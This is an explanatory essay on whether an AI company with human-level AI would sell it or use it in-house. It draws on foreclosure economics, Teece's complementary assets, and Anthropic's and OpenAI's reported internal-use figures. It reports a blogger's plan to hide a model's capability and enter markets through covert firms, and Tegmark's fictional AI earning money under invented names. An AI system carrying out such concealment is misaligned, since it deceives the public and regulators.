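# Whether a company that built human-level AI would sell it or keep it for its own use

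## The argument and the terms it needs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and charge other people to use them. Some customers subscribe to an assistant such as ChatGPT. Others, mostly businesses, connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its answers. API customers pay by the amount of text processed and never hold a copy of the model. OpenAI also aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a goal it wrote into its charter in 2018. Definitions of AGI differ, but a useful one for a question about business is an AI that can do nearly all the mental work of a competent human professional.

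A common argument holds that the sales and the aim do not go together. Why would a company that had such an AI rent it out, when it could put the AI to work in place of its own staff, speed up its research and beat its customers at their own trades? And if no company would, then any AI that a stranger can rent with a credit card must fall short of AGI. Written out in steps:

1. An AGI can do the work of skilled staff at low cost.
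2. The owner of such an AI earns more by using it than by renting it out.
3. Companies do what earns them most.
4. So a company that had an AGI would withhold it: keep it from outside users and use it inside the company.
5. This AI is on sale.
6. So this AI is not AGI.

Everything down to the withholding is a prediction about what a company would do. The conclusion is an inference from what a company did to what its product can do. It is easy to accept or reject the whole thing in one go, but the prediction can be roughly right while the inference fails. Suppose most owners of an AGI would keep it to themselves most of the time. That is a decent forecast. It does not get anyone to "this AI is not AGI", which follows strictly only if no owner of an AGI would ever sell it, for any reason, at any date. (How much a sale still tells an outsider when the forecast is merely likely is a matter of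 probabilities, and a separate one.)

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that the AI on sale is not an AGI. The company could still be selling an older model while keeping an AGI for its own use. A company's refusal to sell a model also does not show that the model is an AGI, since the company might keep it back because it costs too much to run or is dangerous.

### Where the argument comes from

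The physicist Max Tegmark told the prediction as a story in 2017. In *The Last Invention of Man*, in Nautilus, a secretive group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus whose best skill is programming other AIs. Prometheus redesigns itself over the course of a Friday, and by nightfall the team has it earning money. The first stop is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online chores for pay. For every dollar the team spends on rented computing it takes in more than two, under thousands of invented names, until it reaches about a million dollars a day and can't go higher without drawing attention. Then the team starts a media company, passes off the AI's cartoons as the work of independent studios, and after three months is taking in over $100 million a day. At no point do the Omegas sell anyone access to Prometheus. (They do consider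 the stock market, and decide that selling their own products would pay much better.)

Two years later Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, made roughly the reverse of this argument. The sceptic concludes from a product on sale that there is no AGI, whereas Altman used an AGI that did not exist yet to explain why he had no product to sell. *AI Generated Business*, a report by the journalist Brian Merchant (2024) for the AI Now Institute, gives the exchange in full. At a live StrictlyVC event in the spring of 2019, Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. He answered that it had never made any revenue, had no plans to, and had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue". It had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed, and Altman granted that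 it sounded like an episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* but said that he believed it. The original is a video of the interview, which Merchant dates to May 18, 2019.

The remark has changed a little in the retelling. The columnist Matt Levine (2025) quoted it nearly word for word in October 2025, in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*. By December, in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users (Correct)*, he had shortened it to building a superintelligence, asking it how to make money and then doing that, or "We will create God and then ask it for money." Altman had spoken of a generally intelligent system, not a god. More importantly, he never said that OpenAI would keep the system to itself. An AGI asked for a business plan might well recommend selling subscriptions. Altman committed himself only to the order of events, with the AI first and the revenue afterwards.

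OpenAI's other announcements that year help explain why anyone would invest on those terms. In March 2019 it had set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and staff could earn a limited return and anything above the limit went to the original nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe them. In July, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI said that building a product to cover its costs would mean changing its focus. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", as quoted by Merchant. This is about as close as OpenAI came in 2019 to the argument's prediction, since it offered to license the earlier technology but left open what would happen to the AGI. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025. *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025) explains that the old structure had made sense when there might be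 "one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". So OpenAI made its 2019 promise when it thought that a single project, possibly its own, might end up far ahead of everyone else.

By 2026 several essays had predicted that AI companies would take over other industries. Some were responses to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked how the AI labs would ever make money. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026), an entry for Patel's essay prize, proposes that labs deploy their models internally and spin up "internal companies". The blog Bayesian Investor describes a similar outcome, in which an AI company turns into something like a startup incubator and its strongest models, which are never released to the public, work as the startups' employees. *The Last Company*, by the pseudonymous blogger catboosted, goes furthest. It argues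 that once a lab has a model three to five times as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, it can keep selling smarter models or it can "Gate the models, gut the economy, reap the rewards". The essay pictures Anthropic opening hospitals, laboratories and a bank. It advises the lab never to make the model publicly available, not to disclose the leap in capability, and to enter each market through firms with no clear tie to the lab.

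Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming human-level AI. It argues that the decision depends on a company's lead, meaning the time a rival needs to match the company's best model. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several are level, the profit is in products built on the models. But a lab with a narrow lead may do best to stop selling its newest model and use it to build products that competitors, limited to the previous generation, cannot. Big Technology concedes that this may seem unlikely, and reports that Altman disavowed it in an interview that week.

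Forum posters usually make the same argument in two or three sentences. They say that an AI that could beat every competitor is too good to rent out, so its owner would enter one field after another, starting where a small investment brings the highest return and using the profits from each field to enter the next. A LessWrong post, *what working on ai safety taught me about b2b saas sales*, makes a version of this argument about programming alone. It argues that large technology firms draw much of their power from cornering the market in skilled engineers, that AI that can code threatens this power, and that the firms therefore have strong reasons to limit public access to models that code well.

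All of these are predictions. The inference from a sale is harder to find in writing, though people often make it in conversation. The blogger rednur01 comes close to making it. After complaining that the language models of the day struggled to count the letter r in "strawberry", the blogger concludes that this was certainly not the technology that would help AI companies "capture every industry", and that the companies gave customers access to it to train it further.

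### What counts as AGI

Most of the trouble with the argument's last line comes from its last word, "AGI", which has several definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fifteen months later, the Microsoft announcement described it as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. A later statement of OpenAI's plans used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, the book version of the Omega story, requires a system to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling*, a market on the prediction site Manifold about companies that mainly sell a model over an API, requires a single model that can solve any "Human-complete" task, a phrase at least one reader had to look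 up.

The definition of AGI matters because it determines whether a given sale refutes the prediction. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk was suing OpenAI partly on the ground that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, was already an AGI. If Musk's definition was right, a company had built an AGI and sold it to the public, which refuted the prediction. By Tegmark's definition, GPT-4 plainly wasn't an AGI, and the prediction would lead us to expect its sale. Altman's use of the term has also shifted. Digital Trends noted in January 2025 that he was now forecasting an AGI that would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", which would give a company no obvious reason to stop selling its models.

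The argument works only if "AGI" means the same thing throughout. Someone might argue for the prediction with a superhuman AI in mind, such as one that runs a hospital system better than any hospital company, and then apply the conclusion to human-level AI, probably without noticing the change. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI can do nearly all of a competent accountant's work and still fall well short of outperforming every firm in the world.

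The competent-professional definition also leaves open some things that the premises assume. It doesn't limit what the AI costs to run. An AI that could do a lawyer's work but cost more per hour in chips and electricity than the lawyer earns would be an AGI, yet it would fail the first premise, which is about skilled work *at low cost*. The definition also doesn't require a lead over rivals, so four companies could each have an AGI with none of them ahead. And it covers only mental work, so an AGI might be able to design a factory but not build it.

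### From general release to secrecy

Selling and keeping are two ends of a range, and real and fictional companies have taken most positions along it.

- General release means offering a model to anyone who pays or signs up. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in November 2022, at first for free.
- In a restricted release only chosen partners get the model, or the public gets a version with some abilities blocked. In February 2019 OpenAI let technology reporters try its text generator GPT-2 and refused it to everyone else.
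- A company can sell finished work instead of access. The customer buys what the AI made and never gets to instruct the AI. The Omegas' viewers pay 49 cents for an episode of a cartoon.
- Withholding keeps the model from outside users while the company uses it. Before ChatGPT, Google had chatbots in-house and did not offer the public a comparable one, partly, according to Merchant, for fear of public anxiety and bad press.
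- Secrecy is withholding plus hiding that the model exists or what it can do, as in the plan that catboosted lays out.

A film is clearly finished work and an API is clearly access, but some products are harder to classify. Claude Code, the programming tool that Anthropic builds on its own models, is a product, but it counts as access here because the customer still tells the model what to do.

A company can also be at several points on the scale at once. Anthropic sells both Claude Code and API access. In the same month, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2's results, demonstrated the model to reporters and kept it from the public. The Omegas combine finished work with complete secrecy, while the rest of their company continues to sell ordinary AI applications. The combination that matters most for the argument is a company that sells its second-best model to everyone and keeps the best one,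 because a customer who sees only the product could not tell that company from one with no better model in reserve. Internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model for its own work, is compatible with every point on the scale, because a company that sells a model can still use it.

### Compute and the other terms

A company can run short of compute, the computing power it can use to train models, do research or serve customers. Running a finished model to do work, as opposed to training it, is called inference, which is different from the logical inference that the argument also contains. Answering a request is inference in the technical sense and uses up compute, whether the request comes from a customer or an employee.

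Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on part of the other model's ability. A rival can do this with ordinary access and doesn't need a copy of the model, so a company that sells access to its frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given date) also gives rivals outputs to train on. One response is foreclosure, in which a supplier refuses to supply its competitors or supplies them with a worse product. catboosted worries less about distillation than about rival labs hiring away the researchers who know how the model works.

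Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the other things a firm needs to earn money from an invention, such as customers, data, licences, factories and trust. In the imagined Anthropic hospital, the AI could plan visits, keep records and advise doctors, but Anthropic would still need a building, an operating licence, nurses and willing patients.

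## Selling the AI's labour compared with using it in-house

The argument that no company would sell an AGI depends most on the premise that the owner earns more by using the AI than by renting it out. But the owner sets the rent. Suppose a copy does work worth $300,000 a year. Renting it out for $50,000 would give away $250,000, but a customer with no cheaper way to get the work done would pay $250,000 and still come out ahead. The owner would then collect most of the money without having to open an office or find clients for the work.

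### One profit to collect

Economists studied this problem long before AI because it kept coming up in antitrust cases. The question is whether a company that is the only maker of something other firms need should sell it to them, or shut them out and take over their trade. In the 1970s, Robert Bork, Richard Posner and others of the Chicago School of law and economics argued that the company gains nothing by shutting them out. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) sets out the reasoning. There is only one monopoly profit because there is only one final market, and the sole supplier can already collect that profit through the price of the input.

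In a hypothetical example, people pay $200 to have a tax return prepared, and a tax firm spends $50 a return on offices and advertising, on top of what it pays for the AI. A sole supplier of the AI can charge the firm nearly $150 a return. If the supplier opened its own tax firm with the same costs, it would earn the same $150. If it ran the firm less efficiently than the specialists and spent $70 a return, it would earn $130, less than it would by selling the AI.

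This reasoning strongly influenced American law. *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement* (2018), which argues for stricter enforcement, lists it among the three main arguments that Chicago School commentators used against policing mergers between suppliers and their customers.

The one-profit result assumes a sole supplier, which is also when keeping an AGI in-house looks most tempting. With several suppliers, the rent each can charge falls, and customers keep more of the gain. But that doesn't give the AI company a reason to keep its AI in-house, because the in-house profit falls too. Once every tax firm can rent a similar AI, the AI company's own tax firm has no special advantage.

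### Where the price falls short

The result holds only if the seller can collect nearly all of what its buyers gain. Fumagalli and Motta (2019), in *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure*, observe that earlier theories of why a supplier might refuse customers all depend on some failure to do so. (Their own theory adds a supplier that gives up profit now to protect its profit later.)

One such failure comes from charging everyone the same price. Suppose law firms could use 1,000 copies of an AI, each worth $400,000 a year to them, and translation agencies could use 9,000 copies, each worth $60,000 a year. Together the copies are worth $940 million a year to the buyers. At a price of $60,000 the seller takes in $600 million, and at $400,000 it loses the translation agencies and takes in $400 million. The best single price therefore leaves $340 million with the law firms, which gives the AI company a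 reason to open a law firm of its own. Charging by the amount of text processed helps a little, since heavy users pay more, but a law firm still pays the same for a page of a merger contract as a translation agency pays for a page of a holiday brochure.

Negotiating a price with each customer could in principle recover the difference, but neither side knows what the AI is worth to the buyer. Because the seller has an incentive to exaggerate that value and the buyer has an incentive to claim it can't afford much, some deals that would have benefited both will fall through. This problem is probably milder for AI than for patents, because an AI company can offer a free trial, which most inventors can't do without giving the invention away.

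Selling can also fail in a subtler way when customers compete with one another. Rey and Tirole compare the supplier to a patent holder who can't promise to stop issuing licences. Suppose that each unit of a product earns a margin of $120 minus $1 for every unit on the market. A single firm would sell 60 units at a margin of $60 and make $3,600. With two licensees, the supplier would like each to sell 30 units and pay it $1,800. But once one has agreed, the supplier can privately offer the other more units. The most profitable second deal is for 45 units, which lowers the margin to $45 and earns $2,025 instead of $1,800. The licensee that paid $1,800 then makes only $1,350 from its 30 units.

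A sensible licensee expects this and pays less from the start. In Rey and Tirole's analysis, two licensees end up with the quantities that ordinary duopolists would choose, here 40 each, and the supplier makes $3,200. With *n* licensees, it makes $14,400 × *n*/(*n* + 1)². For ten licensees that is about $1,190, or about a third of the $3,600 a monopolist could get. The supplier could make the full $3,600 by supplying only its own subsidiary.

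Customers may fear that an AI company will sell to them and then undercut them with a private deal for a competitor. This is a reason to keep the AI in-house, but it applies only when customers compete for the same business. A hospital does not mind if a game studio rents the same model. Sticking to a public price list is a less drastic remedy. Rey and Tirole show that a rule against treating customers differently can help a monopolist by preventing such private deals, and a public price list gives an AI company some of the same benefit.

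The biggest problem with selling AI labour is probably that customers can learn from the product. A rival AI company can buy a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation, whereas an airline doesn't learn how to build jet engines by flying with them. The seller can't make up for that loss through the price it charges honest customers, so it has to count the loss as a separate cost of selling.

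### What inventors have done

EMI, a British company best known for its records, invented the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to build pictures of the inside of the body. It brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost the market lead within six years and left the business two years later. The collapse of its scanner business forced EMI into a takeover in 1979. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper, Teece attributes the failure to EMI's lack of service staff and a reputation among hospitals. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine. General Electric and Technicare already had the staff and the reputation, and they could copy the scanner once it was on sale. Teece thinks EMI should have looked for a partner such as Siemens.

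His general advice depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on which complementary assets are needed to make money from it. Some of these assets are generic, like the machinery for making running shoes, and an inventor can hire them from many suppliers. Others are specialised to the invention. If the invention is hard to copy and the assets are generic, the inventor should license it and save the expense of building anything. If the invention is easy to copy and the critical assets are specialised, the inventor should try to own them, provided it has the cash and imitators can't build them faster.

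Teece's best example of successful licensing is the petrochemical industry. The licensee of a chemical process also needs the inventor's catalyst, which it can't learn to make by analysing it. If the licensee breaks the contract, the inventor stops the supply. An API works in much the same way, since the customer can't easily reconstruct the model and depends on the supplier every day. By this reasoning, a company whose AI is hard to match has less need to take over its customers' industries, which is close to the opposite of the popular argument. But Teece adds that strong protection also gives an inventor time to acquire the complementary assets without racing imitators for them. So a company with a secure lead could either sell its AI's labour or use it in-house, and the choice depends on what the assets cost.

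In *The Product Market and the Market for "Ideas"*, Gans and Stern (2003) ask a similar pair of questions about start-ups, and the possible answers give four cases.

| Can established firms copy the invention? | Do they own assets that it needs? | What the inventor tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not easily | Yes | Sell or license the idea to them |
| Not easily | No | Choose freely between selling and competing |
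| Easily | No | Compete, quickly and quietly |
| Easily | Yes | Deal only with partners known for fairness, or struggle |

Gans, Hsu and Stern tested the idea on more than 100 start-ups in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*. Start-ups were more likely to cooperate with established firms when they had better control of their intellectual property, when venture capitalists backed them (which makes bargaining easier), and when controlling the specialised assets on their own would have been relatively expensive.

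An AGI differs from those start-ups' inventions because it belongs in several rows of the table at once. A drug company owns laboratories, trial networks and relations with regulators, so the developer of an AI that designs drugs has good reason to partner with one. A maker of accounting software owns much less that a newcomer would need. The same AI company might therefore sell to drug companies while competing with makers of accounting software.

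### How many copies to keep

A company can use an AI and sell it at the same time, so it can choose whether to use or sell each copy its compute can run. It should keep copies in-house until the next one would be worth less there than its sale price minus the harm the sale would do to the company.

Here is an invented example. A company can run 1,000,000 copies of its AGI. The first in-house copy is worth about $2 million a year, and the value falls steadily as the company runs through its best uses. The *n*th copy is worth

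$2,000,000 × (1 − *n*/200,000)

a year, so the 100,000th is worth $1 million and the 200,000th nothing. A copy sells for $100,000 a year, and each sale costs the company $20,000 through stronger rivals, which leaves $80,000. The company stops keeping copies when 1 − *n*/200,000 has fallen to 0.04. That happens at *n* = 192,000, so it keeps 192,000 copies and sells the other 808,000.

If the company used the AI only in-house, it would make $200 billion a year. If it sold every copy, it would make $80 billion after subtracting the harm from those sales. The premise that using the AI earns more than selling it is therefore true here, since using it earns two and a half times as much. Yet the company makes the most, about $264 billion, by doing both. The premise compares totals or averages, but the decision to sell a copy depends on how much the last copy would add if sold rather than used in-house.

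If the harm rises to $120,000 a sale, the company loses $20,000 on each sale and stops selling. It uses 200,000 copies itself, and the other 800,000 sit idle unless it finds new uses for them. The table shows this case and a few others, each of which changes one part of the example.

| Change | Copies kept | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 192,000 | 808,000 |
| Each sale does $120,000 of harm | 200,000 | 0 (800,000 idle) |
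| In-house copies are worth ten times as much | 199,200 | 800,800 |
| In-house uses run out at 1,042,000 copies, not 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The company can run only 150,000 copies | 150,000 | 0 |

In this example, making the AI ten times as valuable inside the company greatly increases profit but takes only 7,200 copies off the market. How many copies the company sells depends mainly on how many good in-house uses it has compared with how many copies it can run. The earnings from the best uses, which people usually cite when they argue that an AGI would be too valuable to sell, hardly matter here. The company would withhold every copy only if in-house work for the last one were worth more than the sale price minus the harm from selling it, or if each sale did more harm than it brought in.

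A company might keep its first AGI to itself simply because it lacks the compute to run many copies. If it can run only 150,000, even the last copy can do in-house work worth $500,000 a year, which is more than any customer is offering. The company might begin to sell as it builds more data centres, though demand for copies from its own research could delay this considerably.

The example favours selling in some ways. It assumes that all 808,000 copies find buyers at $100,000. If the price fell as more copies came on the market, the company would sell fewer, though it would still keep no more than 200,000 for its own use. The example also spreads the harm evenly over the sales. If a rival can instead learn most of what it needs from a few thousand purchased answers, the harm is a lump sum incurred with the first sales, and the company faces an all-or-nothing choice. With these numbers and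 no other harm, selling would add $80.5 billion a year to the $200 billion from in-house use, so the company would sell unless the lump sum exceeded that gain.

The company can also use the compute for the 800,000 idle copies to run an older model and sell that, an option the table leaves out. Suppose that an older copy needs the same compute and rents for $30,000, and that rivals learn nothing new from it. Then the newest model is worth selling only if its $100,000 price minus the harm is more than $30,000, so the company withholds it once the harm passes $70,000. I think this is the most plausible form of withholding, because the compute stays in use and customers keep paying.

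### Selling finished work

A company can also sell only finished work, such as software, drugs or chip designs. This counts as in-house use in the example, and it is the obvious way to find work for idle copies. It also reduces two of the problems with selling access, because the company can charge more for a drug than for a brochure, and a rival gets much less material for distillation.

The law favours using the AI in-house in some industries. Teece notes that patents protect new chemical products fairly well but protect processes badly, and that secrecy works only if a firm can release its product to the public without revealing the technology behind it. The owner of an AI that discovers drugs could patent the drugs and keep the AI secret, since selling the drugs would not reveal how the AI works.

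Using an AGI only in-house is difficult because the company would have to enter many industries. Teece considered it "prohibitively expensive" for an inventor to own every complementary asset. He gave the example of the personal computer, which draws on semiconductors, displays, disk drives, networking and keyboards, and argued that no single company could keep up with them all. An AGI weakens this objection because much of what he had in mind was expertise, which an AGI supplies. The company would still need the other assets, and some of them take years to acquire or require outside approval. Human trials of a new drug take years however quickly the AI thought of the molecule, a bank needs a licence and capital, and a factory takes time to build.

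catboosted proposes that a lab start with industries where start-up costs are low, and buy existing firms where antitrust law allows. Buying is faster than building, and Teece points out that an inventor can do it cheaply *before* announcing the invention. Afterwards the owners of hospitals and laboratories know what their assets are worth to the buyer and raise the price. The evidence so far is thin. catboosted cites two trials by the start-up Andon Labs, in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine and then a shop in San Francisco, concedes that neither was a great commercial success, and blames the model's limited intelligence. That may be right, but a vending machine needs about as few complementary assets as any business there is, so even a profitable one would say little about hospitals.

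Regulation could further slow an AI company's expansion into other industries. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the best models tends towards monopoly because models cost so much to train and so little to run. They worry that the winners will extend their power into the industries that use the models. They want regulators to limit such integration and to hold AI services to the same licensing and liability rules as human ones. They accept that these rules may reduce the use of AI in some sectors.

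An AI company that starts competing with its customers, for example by opening a hospital chain, gives them a reason to rent AI elsewhere. When AT&T and the regional American telephone companies were about to compete for calls, the regional companies were also major buyers of AT&T's equipment. Rey and Tirole suggest that the regional companies would have feared poor treatment and turned to other manufacturers, and offer this as a rationale for AT&T's 1995 decision to split off its equipment business. An AI company that enters twenty industries risks losing customers in all twenty, so it has to be confident that its new businesses will earn more than it loses in sales.

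### A model of an AI company that owns its applications

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small version of this choice mathematically. A developer supplies a model for a fee to a separate firm, the deployer, which adapts it into an application. In the second of two periods, a rival developer enters with a competing model. The more the deployer has used the original model, the more cheaply it can adapt that model again, and a number *k* measures the strength of this learning.

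Now let the developer and the deployer merge. The fee between them disappears, so each unit of use brings in its full revenue θ, where an independent deployer would have kept only θ minus the fee. The merged firm puts more effort into the application. Its effort in the first period is

*Q*₁ = (1 + η)θ / 2*c*,

where *c* is the cost of adapting the model and η measures how much the developer does to make adaptation easier. With the values that Xu and colleagues use for illustration, θ is 5 and the high fee is 2.5, so the merged firm makes twice the effort of an independent deployer that pays that fee and gets the same help. The effort also pays off later, because second-period effort is the same expression multiplied by (1 + *kQ*₁).

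In the main version of Xu and colleagues' analysis, the merged firm must use its own model in both periods, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. They find that merging raises the two firms' joint profit when *k* is above a threshold and can lower it when *k* is below. The effects on consumers and on society as a whole follow the same pattern, each with its own threshold. In an extension, the merged firm can use the rival's model for some of its work, which reduces any loss to society from the merger.

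In Xu and colleagues' model, merging the AI's developer with its deployer can lose money even before counting the cost of buying the deployer. The loss comes from passing up a better alternative, which an AGI company far ahead of its rivals wouldn't have. For such a company, the model leaves mostly the benefit, an application free of the internal fee. But the model holds the quality of the original AI fixed and includes only one deployer, so it leaves out the choice between using the AI in one application and selling it to many customers.

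### Medallion and Amazon Web Services

Renaissance Technologies and Amazon each built something valuable for their own use, but Renaissance kept it in-house while Amazon sold access to it. Renaissance, a hedge fund firm, runs the Medallion fund, which trades on statistical patterns in prices and has one of the best records in investing history. The firm stopped taking new outside money for the fund in 1993 and by the mid-2000s had returned the remaining outsiders' money, leaving the fund essentially to its own people. Since 2006, Amazon Web Services has rented out computing and storage to anyone, including Netflix, which competes with Amazon's own video service.

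The keep-or-sell rule explains both. Medallion's trades move the prices they exploit, so the strategy can absorb only so much money before returns shrink. Renaissance's staff can supply that much themselves, so outside money would only displace theirs. Renaissance is in the same position as the company with 150,000 copies and good in-house work for all of them. It does sell the public other funds, which use different strategies and have performed much worse. An AI company might similarly sell its older model and keep the newest.

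Amazon can build another data centre whenever customers will pay for it, and its own retail and film businesses could never use them all. Renting computing capacity to its rival Netflix also does Amazon little harm, because Netflix could rent from Microsoft or Google instead. Rey and Tirole conclude more generally that a supplier may want to sell limited amounts to customers it competes with if they would otherwise buy an inferior substitute elsewhere.

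An AGI could do both kinds of work. It would resemble Renaissance's Medallion fund if it were used to find mispriced shares, because the profit disappears once others can find the same shares. Bookkeeping would make it more like a data centre, since one firm's good bookkeeping doesn't make another firm's less useful. Renaissance can keep its trading system and sell something else because they are separate products. A general-purpose AI is a single product, so a customer who rents it for bookkeeping can also ask it about shares, unless the company finds a way to block those requests.

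## Replacing the company's own staff

People who expect a company to keep its AGI in-house often expect it to start by dismissing its own employees. No in-house use would be easier to arrange, because the company already knows the jobs and pays for the work, and it needs no licence, factory or new customer. The company's gain can mostly be calculated, and Anthropic published many of the numbers in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering.

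### What Anthropic would save

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The blogger thezvi, who went through the prospectus, gives its revenue for the twelve months to that date as $35 billion, or about $6.6 million per employee. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts staff costs for the third quarter at $1.711 billion, or about $1.3 million per employee at an annual rate. Nearly two-thirds of that was stock, so the typical salary is far lower. Over the first nine months of the year, staff cost $4.8 billion, or about 15% of revenue.

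An AGI that replaced all 5,300 staff and cost nothing to run would save Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That is a decent saving, but the company's growth is worth more. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the quarter before, which thezvi considered a slowdown. The increase was about $5.2 billion, three times what the staff cost.

If dismissing all its staff set Anthropic's business back six weeks, the delay would therefore cost about as much as the company saved on staff. This assumes that revenue kept growing at 45% a quarter and that Anthropic's margin stayed at its level in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in that period after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing.

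The recorded staff cost is too low, though, because it leaves out much of the stock promised to employees. Anthropic gives them restricted stock units, which become shares once the employee has worked there long enough and the company has gone public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that $23.7 billion of this cost will enter the accounts after the share sale, over an average of about 2.1 years. Very roughly, that adds $11 billion a year to the $7 billion or so that Anthropic already records. Staff would then cost about 27% of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and a delay of about four months would cancel the saving.

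All of this depends on fast growth. A company whose revenue had levelled off would lose nothing from such a delay and would have a much better reason to cut its wage bill.

### Faster work or lower wages

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and about $3.1 billion on staff. If the staff's ideas and judgement raise what the company gets out of its compute by 35%, that gain covers their cost, even without counting their work for customers.

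Anthropic also seems to be spending on speed when it uses Claude internally. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing an amended prospectus, that this use, valued at customer prices, first exceeded monthly staff costs (excluding stock) in April 2026. By September its value was more than 250 times January's. Running Claude costs Anthropic less than customers pay, but Anthropic also told investors that customers want more compute than it has. Some internal use therefore replaces sales, so the customer price is a fair guide to what the company gives up.

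Anthropic was thus passing up sales so that Claude could do more work in-house, but it kept hiring. It told investors that internal use "compounds these gains". Whether that is true depends on how much automated research speeds up later research.

### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figures are about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the other lines. Rai reports that Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions by September. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than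 a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

A share of code measures who wrote the lines. It doesn't measure who decided what to build, or how much faster the work went.

Anthropic's figures for its engineers' speed vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The amended prospectus gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Some of that increase may come from switching from a typical engineer to an average, since a few people running large numbers of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) can raise an average substantially.

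When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is wary of such polls. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

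The lowest estimate is also the most relevant. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. In the same quarter, the company reported 45 times as much code per engineer.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Claude "collaborates" at AL3, where it does large chunks of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February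 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and cautions that its own models did the rating. A model might mistake a confident account of finished work for work that needed little help, or miss a correction that someone made in person. If it makes the same mistakes every month, the rise from under 1% to 26% is more reliable than the 26% figure.

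OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against treating this ratio as the number of researchers the agents could replace. The ratio counts all running time equally, including time spent on dead ends.

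Over six months, the agents succeeded at some tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but more than half of those successes needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. But AI clearly replaced a small amount of the work that colleagues used to do for each other. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

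No outsider has verified any of these figures. OpenAI used an automated classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and describes its measurements as preliminary. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics. A company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, which gives some protection against false figures, but Anthropic was also trying to sell shares and had an incentive to choose impressive measures.

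### Why the remaining people can become more valuable

Forty-five times the code and less than twice the research speed can both be right if writing code was only part of the job. Computer scientists use a formula known as Amdahl's law for this. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, 90 of them writing code and running experiments and 10 deciding what to try and checking the results. Even if AI did all the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take 10 days. If AI eliminates only 40 of the 90 days, the project takes 60 days and goes 1.67 times as fast, which would fit Anthropic's estimate that the speedup is less than double.

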